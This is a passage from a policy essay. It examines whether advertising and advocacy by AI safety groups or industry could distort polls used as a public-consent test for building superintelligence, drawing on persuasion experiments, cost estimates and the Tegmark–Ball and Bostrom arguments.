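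Local disputes over data centers only weakly support the claim that safety advocates caused public opposition to AI. Most safety money has gone to research and policy on risks from advanced AI, not to disputes over water and electricity. Humans First has organised some local protests, but in New Jersey some residents were already objecting. Meanwhile, the industry was paying for advertisements in favour of data centers.

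Local costs may not fully explain opposition to data centers, however. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, a local ban on data centers lost about a third of its support when the alternative was a data center with AI safety rules. Such rules don't protect the local water supply, so that third may have been objecting to AI itself, or at least to the lack of rules for it. If so, a vote on a data center was one of their few chances to express that objection.

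## Estimating how far campaigns can move opinion

An experiment can isolate what a campaign did, which trends, comparisons between countries and election results can't. A researcher picks people at random to see a message, then asks everyone the same questions. Any difference beyond chance between those who saw the message and those who didn't comes from the message, and the size of that difference shows how large the effect is.

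### Messages about AI's dangers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to fit a hypothesis to the results. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Some read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, some read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ only in content.

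The existential-risk headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third, or 6% to 7% of the scale's length. On a 1-to-10 scale also used in the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the scale's length, and the increase was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

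Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. They found no consistent evidence that it does, and people still rated the present harms as more likely. They also found that a handful of headlines can modestly raise belief in catastrophic risk among people who have just read them, which is the result that matters for the symmetry objection. The paper reports no follow-up to show whether the increase lasted.

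*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested a much longer exposure than a headline. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

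Most of them, 54 people, did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Newcomers moved the most, with nine of the 15 who said they had known only a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

These results are weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study had no control group that answered twice without hearing the talk, and some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The results do suggest that an hour of argument can move some people who are new to the subject. The persuasion was open, since the audience knew whose book it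 was and heard objections to it.

Persuading people that a risk is greater doesn't necessarily get them to act on it. In March 2026 Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, released a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. The researchers scored how willing people were to act on each harm. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction lowest at 14. These scores rank the harms against each other, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, or that reading about extinction had no effect. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

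Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who include Seismic Foundation staff, found much the same in a message test with 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best and existential risk did worst. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may therefore be a poor slogan for a mass campaign, whatever its effect on a Harvard audience. Donors who tried to create opposition by advertising extinction would have picked the least effective of the messages these two groups tested. Campaigns that have since switched to messages about jobs and children, which seem to work better, could still be manufacturing opposition.

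Stories can also make a remote risk feel closer. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. The other stories came from news reports, but this one was a hypothetical future event. A campaign that let viewers think it had happened would mislead them.

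### Which side's messages researchers have tested

There is much less public evidence on the effects of messages in favour of AI. Hoes and Gilardi included headlines about AI's benefits, but they report in detail only the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI* is about how the British government could improve attitudes to AI and so speed up its adoption. It relies mainly on a survey of 3,727 adults, which can show what people think but not which message would change their minds.

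In a study described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 workers tasks from either a human manager or an "AI boss", then surveyed them weeks later about using AI in public decisions. Working for the AI hardly changed their views, but factual information about the technology changed them significantly. If this holds more widely, companies can't count on people coming to favour AI just because they use it.

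Several organisations study messages to help campaigners. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) used interviews, group discussions and experimental surveys to develop recommendations for shifting public discussion. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 on the charity funding site Manifund to identify at least three to five areas of concern and framings that make people more ready to act. In its pitch, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the group promised results that "AI safety campaigners/advocates and funders can use immediately". A critic could fairly quote that line as proof that safety advocates look for wording that works, though the group made its request publicly and promised to publish the research.

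Industry may do just as much testing without publishing it. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues note in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024) that the vast majority of political campaigns' own experiments remain private. So the difference in published tests is weak evidence that one side tests more.

### What political advertising achieves

Researchers have studied election advertising far more, and have mostly found small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Participants watched one or two of the advertisements, or a car insurance commercial. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish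 from chance. The effects were similarly small for attacks and promotions, for Democrats and Republicans, and in contested and uncontested states.

The headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had about five times that effect on a scale of the same length. The comparison is rough, because their participants read five headlines and rated a risk instead of a politician. Still, it gives some reason to think opinions about AI are easier to move than opinions about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton, whom nearly everyone had already judged.

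Hewitt and colleagues analyzed the complete archive of one testing company's work for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. It covered 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents, and included the failures that campaigns would normally keep to themselves. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. These are immediate effects on people who had been asked to watch the advertisements.

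The archive also shows why campaigns test messages. An advertisement could easily be 50% more persuasive than average, but neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb reliably predicted which ones would be. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that testing increases the influence of money, because a campaign that finds a better advertisement still needs a large budget to show it to millions of people. This applies equally to money from philanthropists and investors.

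Outside surveys, people often scroll past advertisements. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) studied Facebook and Instagram advertisements that a Democratic-leaning group showed in randomly chosen Florida ZIP codes before the 2018 elections. People saw the advertisements more than 1.1 million times but watched them to the end just over 100,000 times. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote was -0.04 points, although the margin of error allows an effect of about 1.6 points.

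Critics of such experiments say they expose people to too little campaign messaging. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with far more. In 2020 the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Trump in five closely contested states. It showed them to about 1.7 million persuadable voters, an average of 754 times each, and kept a randomly chosen control group out of the campaign. Average turnout did not change, though it rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. The experiment did not measure whom people voted for, so it can't rule out that the advertisements changed some people's choice of candidate.

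### How quickly effects fade, and what the other side does to them

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on how people vote in general elections is zero.

Campaigns persuaded people when they made contact long before an election and researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded. A television campaign moved support by 5.4 points at first. When researchers measured again later, the effect was -0.2 points, with a margin of error from about -3 to 2.6. A mail campaign's effect fell from 3 points to -0.7. These results don't establish precisely how quickly the effects fade, but they suggest that a poll taken during an advertising campaign may measure an effect that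 will soon disappear.

Campaign contact did move the results of ballot measures, where voters decide a policy question directly, by an average of 3.2 points. Kalla and Broockman think this is because a ballot measure has no party label. In a general election, most voters can follow their party, and by the last weeks they have already heard whatever they will remember about the candidates. Superintelligence is more like a ballot measure than a candidate, at least until the parties take clear sides, so the estimate of zero for general elections probably understates what a campaign about AI can do.

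Hearing both sides of an argument also limits framing effects and often eliminates them, according to work by the political scientist James Druckman that Kalla and Broockman cite. But in later experiments with Dennis Chong, on urban growth and a rally by an extremist group, Druckman found that competition changed the influence of framing without removing it, and that the strength of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it. A side with a weak argument therefore can't rely on repeating it, and can lose to a stronger argument even if it has more money.

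The two sides in the AI dispute often don't answer each other. When Build American AI advertises data centers and the Future of Life Institute advertises the dignity of work, a viewer doesn't hear the case for and against building superintelligence. Opinions on that question may be easier to move than the research on competing frames suggests, and whoever explains the subject first may have an advantage. Another study that Kalla and Broockman cite found that new information can change people's attitudes, but that emphasising particular points does little once they have that information.

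### What $10 million and $100 million could buy

These findings allow a rough estimate of how far an advertising campaign could move opinion across the United States:

change in opinion = impressions per adult × share watched in full × effect of one full viewing × share of the effect that lasts

1. Impressions: Acronym's campaign bought about 1.3 billion impressions for $8.9 million, or roughly $7 per thousand. At that price, $10 million buys 1.4 billion, which is about 5 for each of some 270 million American adults.
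2. Full viewings: In the Florida experiment, people watched about 9% of the impressions to the end. That turns 5 impressions into about half a full viewing per adult.
3. Immediate effect: Hewitt and colleagues' averages of 0.8 to 2.3 points serve as the effect of each full viewing.
4. Decay: The low case assumes that nothing lasts, as the repeat measurements suggest. The high case assumes that half lasts, because the top of the later margin of error in the television study, 2.6 points, is about half of the original 5.4.

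| | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions per adult | 5 | 53 |
| Full viewings per adult | 0.5 | 5 |
| Change before any fading | 0.4 to 1.1 points | 4 to 11 points |
| Change that lasts | 0 to 0.55 points | 0 to 5.5 points |
| Check: $200 per vote | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |
| Check: mailings at 50 cents each | 0.1 points | 1.4 points |

The two checks use other methods, and both give results in the lower part of the range. In their simulations, Hewitt and colleagues use an estimate from earlier research that one net vote costs $200 in television advertising. At that rate, $100 million would persuade half a million people, or 0.2% of adults. The second check uses twelve mail experiments on ballot measures, all from a single study in Kalla and Broockman's collection, which found an average effect of 1.9 points. Assuming a mailing costs 50 cents, $100 million would reach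 about three-quarters of adults and move the national result by 1.4 points.

The high figure for $100 million probably overstates the effect, because it assumes that the fifth viewing persuades as much as the first and that advertisements work as well on a phone as in a survey. Hewitt and colleagues expect effects in the field to be much smaller. But opinion on AI may be easier to move. If one full viewing moved it by 4 points, five times the effect of a 2020 presidential advertisement, and half of that lasted, $100 million would move it by almost 10 points.

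Campaigns can also concentrate their money. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million and began in five states with about 24 million adults in total. If it spent everything there at Acronym's price, each adult would get nearly 50 impressions, almost as many as from a $100 million national campaign. This would still move a national poll by half a point at most, but it might move a poll in Iowa or Maine by several points.

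### Comparing the range with the majorities

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 64% wanted superintelligence either prohibited or delayed until it is safe. Even if a $100 million campaign had produced the full 5.5 points, the figure would still have been over 58% without it. The institute spent about $6 million on outreach in 2025, enough to move opinion by at most a third of a point under the formula.

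Suppose instead that a campaign wanted to raise agreement from 50% to 64%. It would have to win over 14% of adults, or about 38 million people. That would cost around $250 million at the top of the range and more than $7 billion at $200 a person. Industry would need another 34 points to get a majority for building superintelligence under current conditions, which 16% supported in the same poll. That would cost over $600 million in the best case and about $18 billion in the worst. These estimates assume that each dollar persuades as many people as the last, so the real costs would probably be higher.

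Broader safety questions produce even larger majorities. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 89% of 1,928 British adults agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, even if this slows things down. The agree-or-disagree format probably inflated this figure, but a large majority would remain after subtracting both that bias and a 5.5-point effect from advertising.

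Closer poll results are more vulnerable to campaigns. In Napolitan News Service's question about regulation and China, the two answers were only 10 points apart, so they would tie if 5% of respondents switched. A $100 million campaign by either side could conceivably achieve that, and industry already has a message about China that it could use.

### What the estimate leaves out

An objector can reply that safety advocates never relied on advertisements to influence people. The estimate covers only paid messages shown on a screen, and leaves out news coverage, trusted messengers, signals from political leaders and years of work to shape which issues the public hears about. Jacob Coxon's posts, for example, reached an enormous audience without an advertising budget. This is the objector's best reply, because these influences may well be larger than anything in the table and are hard to measure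 in experiments.

News coverage is hard to study because it reaches almost everyone at once, leaving no control group. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after a week of prominent warnings about the technology. The timing is consistent with the warnings causing worry, but also with journalists and the public both reacting to some worrying event. Hoes and Gilardi measured the immediate effect of five headlines. The effect of five hundred headlines over three years is unknown, and multiplying their result by a hundred would not be a sound way to estimate it. Kalla and Broockman explicitly exclude the effect of media coverage from their conclusions.

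Trusted messengers can have much larger effects than strangers. In one primary election experiment that Kalla and Broockman collected, voters were 42 points more likely to support a candidate who visited them in person, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 80 points. Someone who has followed a science YouTuber for years may give that person's views on AI more weight than an advertisement. The formula counts a sponsored video as one more viewing, so it could be badly wrong about the effect of online creators.

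Signals from political leaders could matter even more. If Trump's followers come to treat fear of AI as a Democratic hoax, many may change their answers without having seen an advertisement, and some Democrats may move the other way. By Kalla and Broockman's reasoning, advertising would then have less effect on both groups, because people would have a party position to follow. Industry has better access to political leaders, since David Sacks worked in the White House and safety advocates mostly wrote to it from outside.

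Agenda-setting is slower than advertising. The organisations that safety donors built may be why a prohibition on superintelligence was an idea pollsters could ask about. None of the advertising experiments lasted longer than eight months, and none tested the effect of a whole field of experts forming around an idea.

But an objector who relies on these influences has to show that they were large, since an unmeasured effect could be large or small, and has to separate what donors caused from what they didn't. Donors could pay the salary of a researcher who warned about AI agents, but they did not make OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki. When a warning spreads because reporters found it newsworthy, the companies can answer it in the same newspapers, which they can't do inside an opponent's advertisement.

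Industry has all of these advantages too. Product launches get unpaid news coverage, chief executives appear on television whenever they like, and the companies' chatbots talk to people every day. Margalit and Raviv's experiment is a reason not to assume that daily use makes people favourable to AI, but it tested a short period under an AI boss, not years of help from a trusted chatbot. Anyone who dismisses today's opposition to superintelligence because of influence that nobody can measure would have to dismiss a future majority in favour of building it for the same reason.

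## Deciding what follows for the test of public support

According to the symmetry objection, campaigning makes the public buy-in test worthless. Whether that is true depends on how far campaigns could move the test's result away from what people would conclude after hearing both sides, and on how harmful it would be to act on a wrong result.

### A simple model of the result

Suppose a poll measures support for building superintelligence. Its result has four parts, all in percentage points:

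measured support = considered support + industry's push − advocates' push + wording error

Considered support is the share of people who would be in favour after hearing balanced information and the best arguments on each side. A side's push is how much its campaigning has changed the poll result, which wording error can also raise or lower. If considered support is 45%, industry has added 8 points, advocates have taken away 12 and a slanted question has added 3, the poll will show 44%, which is close to considered support only because the three effects happen to nearly cancel out.

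If industry wins over 10% of adults and advocates put off another 10%, the effects cancel out and total support doesn't change. But a legislator can't tell from the poll that this has happened. Equal spending wouldn't prove it, because one side's message may work better. Any error caused by the poll's wording would also remain. The model also doesn't account for ignorance. People whom neither campaign has reached may never have thought about superintelligence, and their answers could change once they learned more. So the poll wouldn't measure considered opinion even if the campaigns cancelled out or had never run.

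When the pushes are unequal and nobody knows their size, a poll result is consistent with a range of levels of considered support. Suppose each side's push is between 0 and 10 points, and the wording error is at most 5 points in either direction. A result of 40% could then mean considered support of anything from 25% to 55%. A legislature that required 60% would still know that support was too low, because the whole range is below that threshold.

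Errors from question wording could well be larger than the effect of advertising. By the earlier estimate, a $100 million campaign would probably produce a lasting change of no more than 5.5 points, while adding a milder option cut support for a halt by 42 points in one poll. Nobody has measured how much news coverage adds to the effect of either side's campaigning.

### A check against a 60% threshold

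The Statement sets no threshold, so 60% is only an example. If we set wording aside, the verdict depends on the advocates' push minus industry's, or their net push. If measured support is 25%, considered support would reach 60% only if that net push were at least 35 points. If measured support is 55%, 5 points would be enough.

A recent poll gives a figure between these two. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Support was therefore at most 42%, and probably lower. There are reasons for caution. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, also ran the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, and it did the interviews in late September, soon after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Some respondents may also have objected to companies building superintelligence more than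 to superintelligence itself.

| Measured support | Source of the figure | Net push that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll: continue under current conditions | Advocates: 44 points |
| 25% | Hypothetical | Advocates: 35 points |
| 42% at most | Bryson Gillette's 2026 poll | Advocates: at least 18 points |
| About 50% | The 16%, plus people in the 2025 poll who would accept superintelligence once it was safe | Advocates: 10 points |
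| 55% | Hypothetical | Advocates: 5 points |
| 65% | Hypothetical | Industry: more than 5 points |

Polling on data centers offers one measure of how quickly opinion can move. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that opposition to a new data center nearby rose from 49% to 61% between the spring and summer of 2026, while support fell from 21% to 14%. This was the largest change on any AI question the center measured. Americans' views on regulating AI and their expectations of how it would affect the country hardly changed over the same months. Nobody has shown how much of the change came from campaigning. But support fell by 7 points from all causes combined, so a gap of 5 points could close within a season, while a gap of 35 points would need a much larger change than any in that survey.

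The objection therefore matters when the net effect of campaigning, plus any error from question wording, could plausibly be larger than the gap between public support and the threshold. US support for building superintelligence under present conditions is too far below 60% for campaigning to change the verdict. The objection would matter much more if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, because support might then rise to around 50%. If support ever reached 65%, industry's campaigns would be the ones to investigate.

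### Two kinds of error

Manufactured support could lead a legislature to permit superintelligence when the public, after proper consideration, would have refused it, and manufactured opposition could lead it to keep a prohibition that the public would have lifted. A legislature that thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should lift the prohibition once considered support probably meets the threshold. If it thinks wrongly permitting superintelligence is *k* times as bad as wrongly blocking it, it should lift the prohibition only when it is at least *k*/(*k* + 1) confident that considered support meets the threshold. The required confidence is 90% if wrongly permitting is nine times as bad, and 20% if it is a quarter as bad.

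Max Tegmark argues for a very large *k* in Liron Shapira's debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He says people could learn from mistakes with fire and cars, so it was reasonable for fire codes and seat belts to come after many deaths. But he thinks this approach stops being reasonable when a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is too many. He points out that the law forbids him to start plutonium research in his MIT laboratory, however careful he promises to be, and that nobody proposes selling hydrogen bombs first and regulating them after a war. He thinks superintelligence could do more damage than hydrogen bombs, because even the worst nuclear war would probably leave some survivors.

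Mistakenly permitting an AI system is also harder to undo than mistakenly prohibiting one. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a proposal for letting the public report problems with AI systems already in use, argues that consent of the governed is a continuing process and that people must be able to revoke it. A legislature can lift a mistaken prohibition the following year, but it may not be able to revoke permission for a system that has escaped human control.

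This argument is weaker than it looks, because scientists would still have to agree that the system was safe and controllable. An uncontrolled superintelligence would be approved only if the scientists were wrong too. Tegmark can reply that even a superintelligence that works as intended might be irreversible. Once it can do every job more cheaply than people can, he says, people will depend on handouts from a government or a technology company. The scientific condition would not prevent that loss of power.

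In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the fullest case that delay is harmful. Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to popularise worry about superintelligence, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence might lead to cures for much of what kills them. He turns the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book around: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies." He thinks developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal heart condition than Russian roulette.

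His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

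Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people would agree to. In a footnote, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The same inequality would then justify a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years of life, which hardly anyone would vote for.

Bostrom's more detailed models, which allow safety to improve while people wait, are more favourable to a temporary prohibition. If the initial risk is 50% and safety research reduces it by a fifth each year, his basic formula gives an ideal delay of about seven years. The ideal delay is about three years if the initial risk is 20%, and zero if it is 5%. So a prohibition of a few years could be right on Bostrom's own terms if the time were spent making superintelligence safer, but one that lasted for decades would be much harder to defend. *An International Agreement to Prevent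 the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which sets out how a prohibition could work, acknowledges that the delay might last for decades. It also acknowledges that an agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian rule.

Bostrom's analysis counts only people alive now, and he says it doesn't by itself support any policy. Others entirely reject the direction of his analysis. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent".

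The comparison with surgery supports the public buy-in test, because a surgeon who is sure that an operation is worth the risk still needs the patient's agreement. But members of the public disagree about the risk of AI, and a single decision applies to all of them. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while people who are young and comfortable have more reason to wait. If just over 40% of the public withheld support, a 60% rule would make everyone wait, including people who will die soon. If 60% were in favour, the rule would allow a launch that exposed the rest to a risk they had refused.

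Wrongly blocking superintelligence can be irreversible too, since a later vote won't bring back anyone who died during the delay. This makes the gap between the two errors smaller than Tegmark suggests, but wrongly allowing it is still worse. People who die during a delay would have died anyway without superintelligence, while a failed launch could kill people who would otherwise have lived for decades and prevent later generations from being born. How much worse that is depends mostly on the chance of failure, and the two debaters disagreed widely about it. Tegmark put the chance of losing control, without regulation, at over 90%. Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01%.

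### Could superintelligence ever pass the test?

Critics also worry that advocates could use the test to make a temporary prohibition permanent, by continuing to frighten people so that support never became strong enough. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the Statement asked whether any technology, from fire to the cellphone, had ever met both conditions. Probably very few would have met them before people had used the technology. People came to accept many of these technologies by using them, and a prohibition on building superintelligence would prevent that experience.

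Bostrom similarly fears a pause that begins as a short moratorium but "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He thinks this is more likely if the pause comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials introduce it for practical reasons. He also explains how delay could continue without anyone intending it. A swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water may keep deciding to wait another minute, and voters could likewise favour superintelligence in principle but prefer each year to wait. Competition would normally prevent endless postponement, but a single international body that controlled the timing might not face any.

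A 60% threshold also makes blocking easier than approval. Undecided people don't count as supporters, so if 15% were undecided, opposition from 26% would keep support below 60%. If the 30% who told the Future of Life Institute's pollster that nobody should ever build superhuman AI kept to that view, support could not exceed 70%, and reaching 60% would require six out of seven of the remaining adults. A 75% threshold would amount to a prohibition until some of that 30% changed their minds.

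But advocates couldn't block superintelligence just by continuing to campaign. If considered support were 64%, a large advertising campaign might bring the result below 60%, since that would take a net shift of just over 4 points. If it were 80%, advocates would need a net shift of more than 20 points against companies with a great deal of money and, by then, a scientific consensus on their side.

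Two other features of the Statement could produce a veto even without advertising. Because it leaves "strong" undefined, an opponent could dismiss 65% support as too weak and ask for more. Much of the potential support also depends on scientists agreeing that superintelligence is safe. Ball argues that they can't establish this by theory alone, because someone has to build at least large parts of such a system and study it under controlled conditions. If the prohibition covered that research, scientists might never reach a consensus, and the people waiting for one would never become supporters.

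The question put to the public would also matter. Ball imagines the Supreme Court voting on whether a powerful new model is likely to take over the world. He expects all nine justices would say no, and he wouldn't worry much about the result. He would worry about a panel of unions and other interest groups deciding whether the model might eliminate jobs, because they could block something that was good for the country. In a public vote on superintelligence, people would probably weigh all these concerns at once. That isn't a defect if the purpose is to find out whether people want superintelligence, but it means proof of safety might not change enough votes.

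A legislature could reduce the risk of a permanent veto by fixing the threshold before anyone knows the result, exempting controlled safety research, and repeating the vote at set intervals. A misleading campaign could then delay superintelligence by a few years, but advocates would have to keep winning votes to delay it further.

### What abandoning the test would imply

A legislature persuaded by the symmetry objection might drop the public buy-in test and leave the decision to scientists or companies. If it did so because campaigning had corrupted public opinion, it could no longer claim that the public had authorised the present race to build superintelligence, since industry campaigns too. Hardin complains that companies are pursuing a dangerous technology without "broad public consent". An objector who thinks polls only measure campaigning can't answer Hardin by citing a poll, including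 TechNet's, which found 75% support for a single national policy. The neutral polls would hardly help anyway, since only 8% of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too slowly.

The same reasoning would count against most democratic decisions, so it gives no special reason to ignore the public about superintelligence. Interested people pay for campaigns before nearly every election and ballot measure. Kalla and Broockman's average effect of about 3 points on ballot measures is enough to decide a close one. If that influence made a result worthless, close votes on taxes or minimum wages would be worthless too, and so would many laws passed by legislators who narrowly won their seats.

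The objector can narrow the argument by saying that an election doesn't get its authority from the quality of voters' reasons. It is binding because everyone accepted the procedure in advance, and a campaigner who persuades people with bad arguments still wins. A poll has no such authority and is useful only as evidence of what people think. This is a good reply, but it supports having a legislature or a referendum apply the test instead of a pollster, not abandoning the test.

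Ball answers that new technology has never needed a public mandate. In the debate, he said that people should be free to develop and release a technology as long as they don't act with reckless disregard or gross negligence. If it injures someone, the courts can hold the company liable, and standards develop gradually from experience. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the public has authorised the companies' work, since nobody authorised the computer or the internet.

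This answer removes the inconsistency, because an objector who never claimed a public mandate for AI can admit that there isn't one. But it relies on liability, which Ball concedes is a poor remedy for extreme risks. If a company's model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, he said, a lawsuit would bankrupt the company and leave most of the damage uncompensated. Tegmark raised the case in which everyone is dead and the company has no one to pay.

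Ordinary law also requires advance permission for some private innovations. Tegmark's examples include new medicines and nuclear reactors. He says a reactor's builders must show, before starting construction, that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Ball doubts that this approach would work for AI, because regulators can check the chemistry of a jet engine's turbine, but it is much less clear what a company should have to show about a system that can do almost anything. He also thinks that approval systems preserve outdated assumptions and that anyone who proposes a new approval system bears a high burden of proof.

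Tegmark's examples are better precedents for the Statement's scientific condition than for its public one. A drug company has to satisfy experts that its medicine is safe and effective, but doesn't have to show that it is popular. In the debate, Tegmark mostly defended this kind of expert regulator, and Ball remarked at the end that he had spent little time on the Statement itself. Superintelligence, unlike a new medicine, would affect everyone, including people who didn't choose it, and the case for asking the public has to rest on that difference.

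Freedom to innovate is also only a default, which a legislature can change by law. If Congress prohibited superintelligence until the public supported it, that prohibition would be ordinary law as well. Ball's own account of democracy allows for such a prohibition. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that democratic government is "meant to be reactive" and responds to people's impulses. If officials dismissed every public impulse about AI as manufactured, they would have none left to respond to on that subject.

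### Discounting campaigns or seeking considered opinion

A legislature that keeps the test could try to correct the result for campaigning on both sides. Equal discounts would cancel out and leave the result unchanged. Unequal discounts would let whoever chose them decide the outcome. With measured support at 52%, someone who blamed advocates for a net push of 10 points would raise the figure to 62% and permit superintelligence, while someone who blamed industry for a push of the same size would lower it to 42%. Nobody can estimate either push well enough to justify a correction this large.

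A safety margin is more practical, because it requires only an upper limit on the pushes. A legislature that thought industry's net push was at most 5 points could require 65% instead of 60%. But every extra point makes the standing veto more likely. With 30% of adults opposed to superintelligence under any conditions, a margin of just over 10 points would make the requirement impossible to meet. The margin also makes manufactured opposition more effective, even though it protects against manufactured support.

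The alternative is to try to measure considered opinion directly, instead of correcting raw opinion, by giving a representative group of people balanced information and time to question both sides. This fits the objection well, because anyone who says campaigns distort public opinion must have some idea of what undistorted opinion would be. Ball should like this approach too, since he said in the debate that America's founders distrusted "raw democratic impulse" and wanted deliberative bodies to balance it.

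Using considered opinion as the test has two weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the information and the speakers, and the two campaigns would probably shift their fight to those choices. The participants would also reach a considered view while everyone else kept their old opinions. A surgeon can't operate without a patient's consent on the grounds that she would have agreed if she had read the leaflet. Similarly, a legislature can't treat the conclusions of a few hundred people as the consent of the whole country. Considered opinion is therefore better as a check on a public vote than as a replacement for it.

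How much of this a legislature needs depends on how close the result is. At 16% support, or even 42%, several ordinary polls with different sponsors and wording should be enough to keep a prohibition in place. At 55% or 65%, a legislature should find out what people think after hearing both sides before it acts on the number.

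## Setting a standard that is fair to both sides

A legislature that wants a trustworthy answer in a close case should settle how to get one before either side knows who will benefit. A fair procedure would have seven steps:

1. Fix the question, the threshold and the population before measuring anything.
2. Apply one disclosure rule to donors, paid speakers and polls on both sides.
3. Have opponents write the question together.
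4. Measure opinion before and after people hear balanced information.
5. Repeat the measurement after several months.
6. Publish everything.
7. Have a body that neither side funds or appoints run the process.

### Fixing the question first

The survey question could ask whether to permit or prohibit superintelligence, or it could add a third answer, permitting it under strict rules. The third answer would describe people's views better but make the verdict less clear, because someone would have to decide whether it counts as support for building superintelligence. Offering a milder option has cut support for a halt by about 40 points, so anyone who made that decision after seeing the results could choose the verdict.

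The threshold needs to specify whether support is measured among all adults or only those with an opinion. If 55% favour building, 30% oppose it and 15% are undecided, support is 55% by the first measure and 65% by the second. The first counts undecided people the same as opponents, which suits a rule that asks for strong support, while the second stops them from blocking something they may not care about.

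Choosing whose opinion to measure is harder. A national electorate can hold its own government to the result, but a superintelligence built in California would also affect people in Kenya. A worldwide sample would include them, but no institution could enforce the result, and opinion differs so much between countries that the weight given to each could decide the outcome. Measuring national opinion is more practical, perhaps with an international survey for information only.

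This step fails if the people who choose the question already know how people will answer. The Program for Public Consultation, a University of Maryland group, surveys people after briefing them. Its *Common Ground 2026* (2026) covers policies that the group chose because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. That is reasonable for a project about common ground, but in a buy-in test it would let one side ask only questions it expected to win. The opposite danger is that new technology makes the question obsolete. To address this, a legislature could allow revisions but apply them only from the next round.

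### One disclosure rule

The rule could require every group that campaigns on the question to name its large donors, every paid speaker to disclose the payment in the message itself, and every pollster to name the client. Build American AI and Public First Action would both have to reveal donors they now keep private. Viewers would see a label on the message, but the details would fit only in a public database, which mostly journalists would read. The rule would have to require naming the person or company that first supplied the money, because donors would otherwise pass it through another nonprofit.

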